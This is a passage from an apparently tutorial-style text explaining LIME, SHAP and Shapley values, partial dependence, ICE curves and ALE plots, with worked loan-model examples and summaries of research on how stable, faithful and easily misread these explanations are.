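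Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, then analysed the default version for tables. When this version explains a linear model, the width has no effect on the coefficients. But when they explained a non-linear model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as they increased the width. They recommend large widths, which avoid the region where coefficients vanish or change sign, and consider the default width satisfactory. But a large width also makes the explanation less local, as the |x| example shows.

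Having many features also makes the neighbourhood less distinct. With a hundred features, almost every random copy differs from the case in dozens of ways, so the copies are all about equally far away and get similar weights. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features and got low coefficients that were almost all alike. They cut the data to 20 features before training the model they went on to explain. This changed the black box to suit the explainer, so the promise that an explainer does not reduce accuracy no longer applies.

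### Ranges instead of values

By default, LIME divides each continuous feature in tabular data into four ranges with equal numbers of training cases. The explanation can then refer to "income between $40,000 and $60,000", which is easier to read than a coefficient per dollar. But the coefficient then compares the applicant's range with the other ranges, which can mislead readers.

Suppose a black box lowers the predicted risk by half a point for every extra $1,000 of income, and incomes are spread evenly from zero to $80,000. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for linear models takes the average income in the applicant's range, subtracts the average for the other ranges, and multiplies the difference by the model's slope.

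| Applicant's income | Number of ranges | Applicant's range | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39,000 | 4 | $20,000–40,000 | +6.7 |
| $41,000 | 4 | $40,000–60,000 | −6.7 |
| $59,000 | 4 | $40,000–60,000 | −6.7 |
| $41,000 | 5 | $32,000–48,000 | 0 |

The applicants earning $39,000 and $41,000 get opposite explanations although their risk differs by only one point, while those earning $41,000 and $59,000 get the same explanation despite a nine-point difference. With five ranges, the applicant earning $41,000 falls in the middle range, whose average risk equals that of the other ranges combined, so income seems not to matter. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model of ten features, where going from four ranges to five brought all ten coefficients in the explanation close to zero.

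*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites evidence for a common complaint, that methods like LIME give inconsistent explanations when the input changes slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that range boundaries, like the one at $40,000, could be one cause. The analyst can use more ranges or stop dividing the values into ranges, but the explanation then becomes somewhat harder to read.

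### Impossible applicants and hidden features

LIME's default method for tables samples each feature separately, even when features are closely related in the training data. If a lender's file includes the number of open loans and the total owed, LIME can create applicants with no loans who owe $50,000. The black box was not trained on such applicants, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, but they still affect the linear model's coefficients.

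A good R² does not rule out this problem, because it measures the fit on the same artificial cases. The method can also be abused. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) mentions work in which researchers hid a classifier's bias by adding a second model that recognised the explainer's artificial cases.

One remedy is to use real training cases near the applicant instead of inventing new ones. This also removes the randomness, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the fit may be bad in regions with few training cases. An unusual applicant, who may need an explanation most, is likely to be in such a region. The explainer also requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

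The limit K on the number of features has a simpler effect, which is that it can leave relevant features out of the explanation. If our lender shows only one feature, LIME keeps late payments and fits 15 + 35L. The surrogate then predicts 50 per cent for our applicant, 20 points below the black box, and R² drops from 0.89 to 0.59. The reader sees a coefficient that is correct for the fitted model, but no sign that debt affected the black box's prediction.

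### Different answers on repeated runs

With more than a few features, LIME has to sample, so two runs on the same case draw different copies and can give different explanations. Zhou and colleagues trained a forest of 500 trees to tell malignant from benign tumours using 30 features, then explained one prediction 100 times, drawing 1,000 copies per run and showing five features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations.

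They also explained a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, which gives LIME 600 features to choose from. To compare runs, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. It is 1 if the two lists contain the same features, and 0.67 if two lists of five features share four. The table gives averages over all pairs of 20 runs. S-LIME is the researchers' own remedy.

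| Case | LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top feature | S-LIME, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

For the second sepsis patient, two runs of LIME agreed on the most important feature less than a third of the time, and their lists of five typically shared only one or two features. A doctor who saw only one run would have seen no sign of this disagreement. The experiment is a hard test, though, because it used only 1,000 copies for 600 features. It also covers only three cases in detail.

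Instability of this kind is easy to detect by running LIME several times. Visani and colleagues tested a model of default risk, trained on loans from several Italian financial institutions, by running LIME ten times on one applicant. They calculated two scores: the average share of features that two runs have in common, and how often the confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap. With suitable settings, the runs agreed, and the main reasons, a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments, were sensible. When the kernel width and the penalty on large coefficients were badly chosen, the runs gave completely different explanations. The check took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so a lender could run it for every refusal.

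Visani and colleagues point out that agreement between runs doesn't make an explanation faithful. LIME's fit to all four loan files involves no sampling, so it gives the same answer every time, but it is 7.5 points off.

How stable LIME appears also depends on how stability is measured. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports stability scores above 0.95 for the vast majority of its tests, with ordinary LIME often close to 1. It compares runs by cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest coefficients. If one run gives four features coefficients of 50, 40, 3 and 1, and another gives them 50, 40, 1 and 3, the similarity is 0.999 even though the third most important feature has changed. Zhou and colleagues' index would reflect the change.

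### Remedies and their costs

Halving the random error in a LIME coefficient takes about four times as many samples. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that LIME has no rule for how many are enough.

S-LIME supplies one. Each time the algorithm is about to add a feature, it compares the two best candidates and tests whether a new sample would probably rank them in the same order. If not, it calculates how many copies it needs and starts again. Suppose the best candidate leads by 0.8 standard errors with 1,000 copies, and 95 per cent confidence requires 1.645. The algorithm then needs 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200 copies. Two features that matter equally can never pass this test, so Zhou and colleagues capped the number at 10,000 copies for the tumour data and 100,000 for sepsis. Much of the improvement in the table therefore comes from using up to ten or a hundred times as many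 queries.

Whether that is practical depends on how fast the black box is, since querying it takes up most of the time, as *BayLIME* (2020) notes. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. Ten times as many queries would have taken more than an hour and a half for that network.

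Extra queries don't help a linear surrogate when the behaviour it approximates isn't linear. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a network that recognised an Eskimo dog in a photograph with 83 per cent probability. LIME gave the two most important patches coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the top patch visible, the network's probability was 77 per cent, and uncovering the other added 4 points. The two adjacent patches gave largely the same evidence, so the value of one depended on whether the other was visible.

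Sokol and Flach replace the linear model with a regression tree, which can match the black box perfectly under certain conditions. A tree that splits on late payments and then on debt reproduces the loan model without error, using four leaves with risks of 10, 20, 30 and 70 per cent. The applicant can follow the other branch to see that the risk would be 20 per cent without the late payments. But a tree that reproduces every combination of ten yes-or-no features can need 1,024 leaves, and pruning it to keep it readable reintroduces error.

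Other surrogates also give up some simplicity to match the black box more closely. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a model made of connected straight segments and samples more tightly around the case. It reports significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier it tested. Such a model could fit |x| exactly by bending at zero, but the reader then gets two slopes and a turning point instead of one coefficient. The 2026 study of neural decision trees, which are hybrids of trees and neural networks, found them more faithful than linear models or plain trees on most datasets, though their fidelity stayed below 0.9 on two of them. It attributes the simpler surrogates' near-perfect stability partly to their being too inflexible to follow the black box.

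## Dividing one prediction among its features

LIME can give the loan applicant's late payments any score from 35 to 50 points, depending on the kernel width, and it has no principle for choosing the width. SHAP doesn't require choosing a kernel width, but it does require other choices. Lundberg and Lee began with properties they thought any set of scores should have, and showed that only one way of calculating scores has them all. The calculation comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who have earned something together could divide it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and the scores are called Shapley values.

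### Revealing one feature at a time

Suppose someone has to guess the black box's output for our applicant, and the four kinds of applicant in the loan table are equally common. With no information about the applicant, the best guess is the average prediction, 32.5 per cent. If the guesser learns that the applicant has late payments, the best guess becomes 50, the average of the predictions for the two kinds of applicant who have them (30 and 70). Late payments have added 17.5 points. If the guesser then learns that the applicant also has high debt, the guess rises to 70, so debt has added 20 points.

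If the guesser learns about the debt first, the guess goes from 32.5 to 45 and then to 70. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders.

| Order | Late payments add | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 17.5 | 20 |
| High debt first | 25 | 12.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 21.25 | 16.25 |

Because of the interaction, each feature adds more when it comes second, and averaging over the orders splits this extra amount equally between the features. The Shapley values therefore include the interaction only once, whereas removing each feature in turn counted it twice. They add up to 37.5, the gap between the applicant's 70 and the average of 32.5.

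With n features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

v(S) is the average prediction when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the explainer fills in the others. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is what feature i adds once the features in S are known. With three features, for example, the share is a third when S is empty, a sixth when S contains one of the other two features, and a third when it contains both.

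### The properties that lead to the formula

Lundberg and Lee's first property, local accuracy, requires the scores and the starting average to add up to the prediction. LIME's surrogate, which was 7.5 points off for our applicant, doesn't have it. The second property is consistency. If the lender switches to a model in which debt adds at least as much as before, whichever other features the explainer has already revealed, debt's score must not fall. The third property gives a score of zero to any feature that is absent from the case. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out a proof of this uniqueness in machine learning terms.

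An older list of three rules for dividing the total leads to the same formula. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the rules in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Two features that always add the same amount get equal scores, and a feature that never adds anything gets zero. The third rule, additivity, is that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. A lender that averages the predictions of two models can therefore average their scores too.

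Additivity is the rule most open to question. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They also show that without it, one could satisfy the other two rules by giving zero to the features that never add anything and dividing the total equally among the rest. Our applicant would get 18.75 points for each problem. Under this division, a feature with a coefficient of 1 in a linear model would get the same score as one with a coefficient of 100, which is undesirable. Additivity is therefore useful when the model itself is additive, but it is harder to justify for a model full of interactions.

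### What the applicant is compared with

The starting average of 32.5 comes from the background data, which the analyst chooses. If the only reference is an applicant with neither problem, the prediction starts at 10. Late payments add 20 points if they come first and 50 if they come second, so their score is the average, 35. Debt adds 10 or 40, so its score is 25. The two scores sum to 60, the difference between the prediction of 70 and the starting value of 10.

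| Reference | Its predicted risk | Late payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 35 | 25 |
| Late payments only | 30% | 0 | 40 |
| High debt only | 20% | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| All four equally | 32.5% | 21.25 | 16.25 |

The last row is the average of the four above it. A feature scores zero against a reference that has the same value, since switching between two equal values changes nothing. So common problems get smaller scores than rare ones with the same effect, because more of the background cases share them.

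All of these rows are correct, but each compares the applicant with someone different. A lender should choose the comparison that fits the reader's question. Someone who asks why the lender refused them probably wants to be compared with people it approved. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the lender approves the first three kinds of applicant, whose average risk is 20 per cent. Compared with this group, late payments score 28.3 and debt scores 21.7.

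Kumar and colleagues object that the usual starting point, the average over everyone, may not describe any real case. Here the average predicted risk is 32.5 per cent, and no applicant has that risk. Using a single applicant as the reference avoids this problem, but the explanation then depends heavily on which applicant is chosen. If the reference applicant has late payments and low debt, the late payments of the applicant being explained seem not to matter at all.

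### How the cost grows

The exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Two features have 4 sets, 20 have just over a million, and 30 have more than a billion. Finding v(S) for a single set can take a hundred queries if the background data contain a hundred cases.

Sampling makes this manageable. In a simple version, the explainer draws a random background case and a random order of features, then switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much the prediction changes at each step. With 20 features, one pass takes 21 queries and a thousand passes take 21,000. Each feature's average change over these passes is an estimate, so two runs can differ slightly, as they do with LIME.

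Lundberg and Lee's own method, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer queries for similar accuracy. It fits a linear model to altered copies of the case, as LIME does, but without a limit on the number of features and with different weights. If a copy has s of the applicant's n feature values, its weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of the applicant's values has a weight of 0.1, while one that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME gives little weight to copies that are far from the applicant. Kernel SHAP gives them as much as the nearest ones, because a feature comes first in as many orders as it comes last. Copies with all or none of the applicant's values have infinite weight, so the line has to pass through them.

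With the problem-free applicant as the reference, Kernel SHAP fits 10 + 35L + 25D to the loan model. This fit has the same coefficients as LIME's equally weighted fit but a higher intercept. It is exact for the applicant being explained and the reference, but 15 points too high for the two applicants with one problem each.

Some types of model allow shortcuts for calculating the scores. In a linear model with unrelated features, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. The previous section described a black box that lowers the predicted risk by half a point for every extra $1,000 of income. With an average income of $40,000, an income of $39,000 scores +0.5, one of $41,000 scores −0.5 and one of $59,000 scores −9.5. These scores depend on the exact income, while LIME's did not because LIME divided incomes into ranges.

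TreeSHAP is a fast method for tree models. It uses the model's internal structure, so it is not model-agnostic. Kumar and colleagues explain that it uses the number of training cases in each leaf, so it doesn't have to sample. Suppose a tree for the loan model splits on late payments and then on debt, and the explainer has revealed only the high debt. TreeSHAP follows both branches at the first split and weights their predictions, 20 and 70, by each branch's share of the training cases. The shares here are equal, so the result is (20 + 70)/2 = 45.

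Additivity makes dividing a prediction among features much easier for trees than for other models. A forest's prediction is a sum over its leaves, so the explainer can score each leaf separately and add the results. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's contribution. In trees six levels deep, each path has at most six features, which form at most 64 sets, even if the model uses a hundred features.

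### When features go together

So far, late payments and high debt have been unrelated. Suppose instead that they always occur together and half of all applicants have both. A second model predicts the risk as 10 + 60L, which doesn't use debt. It predicts a 70 per cent risk for our applicant and 40 per cent on average. What should debt's score be?

The answer depends on how the explainer fills in the late payments when it has revealed only the debt. It can draw them from all applicants, ignoring their correlation with debt. Half of all applicants have late payments, so the average prediction stays at 40, debt gets no points and late payments get all 30. Kumar and colleagues call this the interventional approach.

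In the conditional approach, the explainer instead draws the late payments only from applicants with high debt. All of them have late payments, so revealing the debt raises the average from 40 to 70, and revealing the late payments then adds nothing. In the opposite order, late payments add 30 and debt adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 15.

The case for the interventional score is that the model doesn't use debt. An applicant who sees a score of 15 for debt may pay it off to lower the predicted risk, but the prediction would stay at 70. Kumar and colleagues cite Merrick and Taly, who consider it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output.

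People who favour the conditional score often want to find proxies. A lender that leaves race out of its model but includes neighbourhood can reproduce much of the same discrimination. An interventional audit would give race a score of zero, but a conditional audit can give it a positive score, because knowing someone's race helps to predict their neighbourhood and therefore the model's output.

The conditional approach also avoids impossible cases. In this population, nobody has one problem without the other. The second model and the original loan model therefore give the same predictions for everyone in it, 10 per cent for people with neither problem and 70 per cent for people with both.

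| Model | Filling in | Late payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 60L | Interventional | 30 | 0 |
| 10 + 60L | Conditional | 15 | 15 |
| Original loan model | Interventional | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Original loan model | Conditional | 15 | 15 |

The two models' interventional scores differ only because the models give different outputs for people who don't exist. As with LIME's artificial cases, these outputs can be arbitrary or designed to hide a bias, and Kumar and colleagues cite work that used this method to hide a bias from Kernel SHAP.

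Conditional scores also have problems. The explainer has to estimate how the hidden features depend on the known ones for every possible set of known features, and errors in these estimates affect the scores. The scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes, as Kumar and colleagues show by adding an exact copy of a feature. In the original loan example, with all four kinds of applicant equally common, adding a second column identical to debt leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the score for late payments from 21.25 to 22.5. The two debt columns get 7.5 each, or 15 in total, where debt alone had 16.25.

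This is a serious drawback for scientists who want to know which variables matter. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) examines a global version of Shapley scores, which measures a feature's contribution to accuracy. With conditional filling-in, a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of all the other features. An irrelevant gene that correlates with an important one would therefore seem to matter.

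Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by other researchers to settle the division with causal knowledge, keeping only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If high debt causes the late payments, debt comes first in the second model and gets all 30 points, even though the formula doesn't contain it. If late payments cause the debt, debt gets no points. Debt's score can therefore be 0, 15 or 30 for the same model and applicant.

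The choice between the approaches, which Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22, is easier once the question is clear. An applicant who wants to know what the model used should get the interventional score, and an auditor looking for proxies needs a conditional one. But the name SHAP covers both. Lundberg and Lee define their scores conditionally, but Kernel SHAP then assumes that features are independent, so it calculates interventional scores. TreeSHAP's leaf counts reflect correlations between features in the tree, and Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional. But it can't credit a feature that no tree splits on, so it would give debt a score of 0 in the second model.

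### Do the scores measure importance?

A Shapley value is easily mistaken for the effect of changing a feature. For the applicant with both problems, paying off the debt would lower the risk by 40 points, from 70 to 30 per cent, which is below the lender's cut-off of 50. Debt's Shapley value is only 16.25 points because it averages that effect with other comparisons. Someone who subtracted it from 70 would get 53.75 per cent and wrongly conclude that paying off the debt couldn't lead to approval.

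Even the sign of a feature's score can mislead readers about how changing the feature would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues give the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a score of +2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, because 2 is the highest output the model can give. But with an above-average x and a positive score, the person could easily conclude that a higher x would raise the output further.

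They also consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. The product averages zero until every feature is revealed, so the last one revealed gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders divides the credit equally. If the features are 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5, although one is a hundred times the other. One could defend equal credit here, because replacing either feature with its average would reduce the product to zero. But the reader still can't tell from the scores which value was unusual.

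Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a more radical objection. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) they showed that even exact scores, with no sampling error, can give a feature that matters zero and one that doesn't matter a positive score. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model of two yes-or-no features, A and B:

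| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1. When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so the output can't change unless A does. With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Revealing A first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Revealing B first raises it to 1.25, and revealing A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's score is the average of these two changes, which is 0. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is 0.25.

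The arithmetic is correct, but what it proves depends on what "important" means. Huang and Marques-Silva use a logical definition. They look for sets of features that guarantee the output when held at their current values, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Here, only A is relevant. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that a feature irrelevant by this definition stays irrelevant if one counts only the sets with the fewest members.

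Shapley values instead measure how the expected output changes as one learns the features. Learning that B is 1 does raise the expected output, from 0.75 to 1.25. A's score of zero is harder to defend to a reader who takes it to mean "no effect", because it combines two effects that cancel out. A scores +0.5 against the reference with both features at 0, and −0.5 against the one with only B at 1. Showing the scores for each reference would reveal this but make the explanation longer.

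Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how often the two definitions disagree across all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67 per cent of them, some irrelevant feature had a non-zero score. In 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs, and in 1.90 per cent an irrelevant feature had the largest score.

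These percentages count a function if the problem occurs for even one of its 16 inputs. Out of all the inputs, at most about one in ten had an irrelevant feature outscoring a relevant one. The percentages also cover every possible function, and most of these are much more erratic than a model trained on real data. The most common disagreement can also be harmless. In the lender example, low debt alone guarantees approval at a cut-off of 50 per cent, so for an applicant with low debt and late payments, the late payments are irrelevant by the logical definition. A quarter of all applicants are refused, which puts this applicant 25 points below the average refusal rate. Shapley values divide that difference into −37.5 points for low debt and +12.5 for late payments. Many readers would want to know that the late payments counted against the applicant, even if they weren't enough for a refusal.

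The rarer reversals are harder to justify. In Marques-Silva and Huang's example of a small decision tree, changing any one of three features would flip the decision, and each scores −0.12. The fourth feature scores 0.17, even though changing it can't affect the decision while the other three stay the same. Such cases also occur outside yes-or-no models. Létoffé and colleagues construct a model in which small changes to the input can cause only small changes in the prediction, and its scores are misleading in the same way.

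The critics want to keep Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects existing SHAP scores for uses that demand rigour, but still averages over orders. It changes the value of a set of features to 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the table above, A would get 1 and B 0, as the logical definition requires.

Unlike the old scores, the new ones can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For a numerical prediction, the analyst also has to decide how large a change counts as a different output. If that threshold is below 40 points, our loan applicant's late payments and debt get half the credit each, because holding either one constant still allows the risk to fall by 40 points or more. If the threshold is between 40 and 50, late payments get all the credit, because holding them constant keeps the risk within 40 points of 70, while holding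 the debt constant allows a fall of 50.

Guarantees are also hard to check for a complex model, and *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) notes that the number of sets to list can grow exponentially. The model-agnostic version therefore checks guarantees only on a sample of cases. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap between 0 and 1 that gives most weight to the top places. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to zero on images of digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which fits the larger datasets better than the smaller ones. Low overlap is to be expected anyway, because the scores measure different things.

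There is some evidence that SHAP's scores describe how models behave overall. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests how well models' predictions can be rebuilt from their explanations. For SHAP, this meant averaging each feature's scores over cases with similar values, then adding up the results across features. On real data with related features, the rebuilt predictions were closer to the models' own than those rebuilt from LIME or from two methods based on plotted curves. When the features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than one of the curve methods. Because the test uses averages over many cases, it can't show that the scores for one applicant put the right feature first.

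### From one prediction to a ranking

Analysts often turn these local scores into a global ranking. They calculate SHAP scores for every case in the training data, ignore the signs, and average the results for each feature. The standard SHAP software does this and draws the averages as a bar chart. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning developers for *Summarize with Caution* (2021), and all ten said they used such rankings somewhere in their work.

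The signs have to go because positive and negative scores cancel out. In the loan model, they average exactly zero for both features:

| Applicant | Late payments score | Debt score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | −13.75 | −8.75 |
| Late payments only | +13.75 | −16.25 |
| High debt only | −21.25 | +8.75 |
| Both | +21.25 | +16.25 |
| Average, ignoring signs | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The ranking puts the payment record first, but for the applicant with only late payments, debt has the larger score. A loan officer who relied on the ranking would give that applicant the wrong main reason.

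The average can be much more misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of applicants have been bankrupt, which adds 60 points to the predicted risk, and half have recently moved house, which adds 3. Bankruptcy scores 59.4 for those who have been bankrupt and −0.6 for everyone else, so its average, ignoring signs, is about 1.2. Moving house scores 1.5 for those who have moved and −1.5 for everyone else, so its average is 1.5 and it ranks higher, even though bankruptcy has a far larger effect on the applicants who have been bankrupt.

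Okeson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Capital gain came third in the usual ranking by average score, with 0.73 against 0.43 for hours worked per week. But it was among the three most important features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for hours worked. Capital loss came eighth by average score but second by the range between its highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme losses. Okeson and colleagues suggest giving developers several such rankings, so that they can spot features whose rank changes between them as worth investigating.

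## Plotting how predictions change with a feature

A ranking can show a lender how much a feature matters overall, but not whether higher values raise the prediction or where in the feature's range the effect occurs. A plot of the model's output across the feature's values can show both. The explainer draws the plot by changing only that feature in real cases and recording the new predictions. The main kinds of plot differ in which changes the explainer makes and how much it averages the results.

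### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot, which answers this question: what would the model predict on average if every case had a given value of the feature? For a value v, the formula is

PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, rᵢ)

The sum runs over the N cases in the dataset, and rᵢ stands for case i's values of all the other features. The explainer sets the feature to v in every case, queries the model on each one and averages the predictions. It repeats this for a series of values and joins the averages into a curve. With 1,000 cases and 50 values, that takes 50,000 queries.

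The loan model needs only two values for late payments, 0 and 1. With the four kinds of applicant equally common, the predictions are:

| Applicant | Risk with late payments set to 0 | Risk with late payments set to 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| Late payments only | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| High debt only | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| Both | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 15% | 50% | +35 |

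The partial dependence of risk on late payments therefore rises from 15 to 50, and on debt from 20 to 45. These increases of 35 and 25 points are the coefficients LIME found when it weighted all four files equally. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model if the features are independent, as they are here.

### One curve per case

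No applicant in the table has the average rise of 35 points. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging and drawing a separate curve for each case:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows what the model would predict for case i if only this feature were different. Plotting ICE curves takes no more queries than computing the partial dependence curve, which is their average.

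For the loan model, this gives the two lines described earlier, one rising from 10 to 30 per cent for applicants without high debt and the other from 20 to 70 per cent for those with it. The partial dependence plot shows an average predicted risk of 50 per cent for applicants with late payments, exactly the lender's cut-off, although none of them has that predicted risk.

Averaging can also hide an effect. Goldstein and colleagues trained boosted trees on 1,000 simulated cases. In about half of them, each unit increase in a feature lowered the outcome by 5, and in the rest it raised the outcome by 5, depending on the sign of another feature. The partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the feature didn't matter, while the individual curves formed an X.

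A similar pattern appeared in real data from a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence of the predicted depression score on treatment was flat. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points, which Goldstein and colleagues consider clinically significant. When they coloured each patient's curve by marital status, they found that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

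If a feature has no interactions in the model, its individual curves are parallel and differ only in height. If the curves fan out, the size of the effect varies between cases. If they cross, changing the feature changes which of two cases has the higher prediction. Differences in height can make these patterns hard to see, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift all the curves to start at zero. The two loan lines then run from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 50. For features with many values, a plot of the curves' slopes shows where in the feature's range the interaction occurs.

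Readers also need to know which scale the plot uses. If a model always multiplies the odds of default by 2.25 for late payments, a risk of 10 per cent rises to 20 per cent and a risk of 50 per cent rises to 69 per cent. The lines fan out on a percentage scale but are parallel on a logarithmic scale of odds.

The model may also have learned an interaction from a chance pattern in its training data. Goldstein and colleagues suggest a visual test. The analyst makes 19 artificial datasets that contain no interaction with the feature, trains the same kind of black box on each, and hides the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. If the real plot looked no different from the others, a viewer would have only a 1 in 20 chance of picking it out. They found the real plot easy to identify for the depression trial, but a similar test on wine data gave only modest evidence of an interaction.

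### Features that move together

Partial dependence has a different problem when features are correlated. For example, a model might compute f = x₁ × x₂ on data where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1. To find the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.9, the explainer sets x₁ to 0.9 in every row and leaves x₂ unchanged. The x₂ values average 0.5, so the result is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Repeating this for every value of x₁ gives the straight line 0.5x₁.

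However, every real person with x₁ = 0.9 also has x₂ = 0.9, and the model predicts 0.81 for them. Almost all the cases used to calculate 0.45 are impossible, such as one with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2.

One remedy is to average the predictions only over real cases with x₁ near 0.9. The resulting curve, x₁², matches the predictions but combines the effect of x₂ with that of x₁. For the earlier model 10 + 60L, whose applicants all had both problems or neither, the plot for debt would rise from 10 to 70, even though the formula doesn't include debt.

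Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this by averaging changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced the method. At each value of the feature, it measures how much the prediction changes when the feature increases slightly, for cases that already have about that value. It then adds up these changes along the feature's range.

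The explainer first divides the feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases. For each case, it queries the model twice, with the feature at the upper and then the lower edge of the case's interval, and leaves the other features alone. It averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. Finally, it shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero, which is called centring. The formula is

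ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ) ] − c

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains v. The inner sum covers the nₖ cases in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The constant c centres the curve.

With ten intervals, the cases between 0.4 and 0.5 have an average x₂ of 0.45. Raising x₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 therefore adds 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 to their predictions on average. The steps from 0 to 0.5 add up to 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.45) = 0.125. This is 0.5²/2, and before centring the whole curve is x₁²/2. (Centring subtracts 1/6.)

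| x₁ | Prediction for real cases | Partial dependence | ALE before centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both curves rise by 0.5 in total, but the partial dependence line has the same slope, 0.5, everywhere. The ALE curve's slope is 0.1 at x₁ = 0.1 and 0.9 at x₁ = 0.9. These ALE slopes show how strongly the model responds to a small change in x₁ for people who have those values. The height of an ALE curve, however, is not a prediction for anyone.

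ALE also takes less computation, because it needs only two queries per case, however many intervals there are. Partial dependence needs one query per case for every point on the curve. In Apley's test on census data for 30,162 people, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve with 100 points took about 9 minutes.

### Why models go wrong on impossible cases

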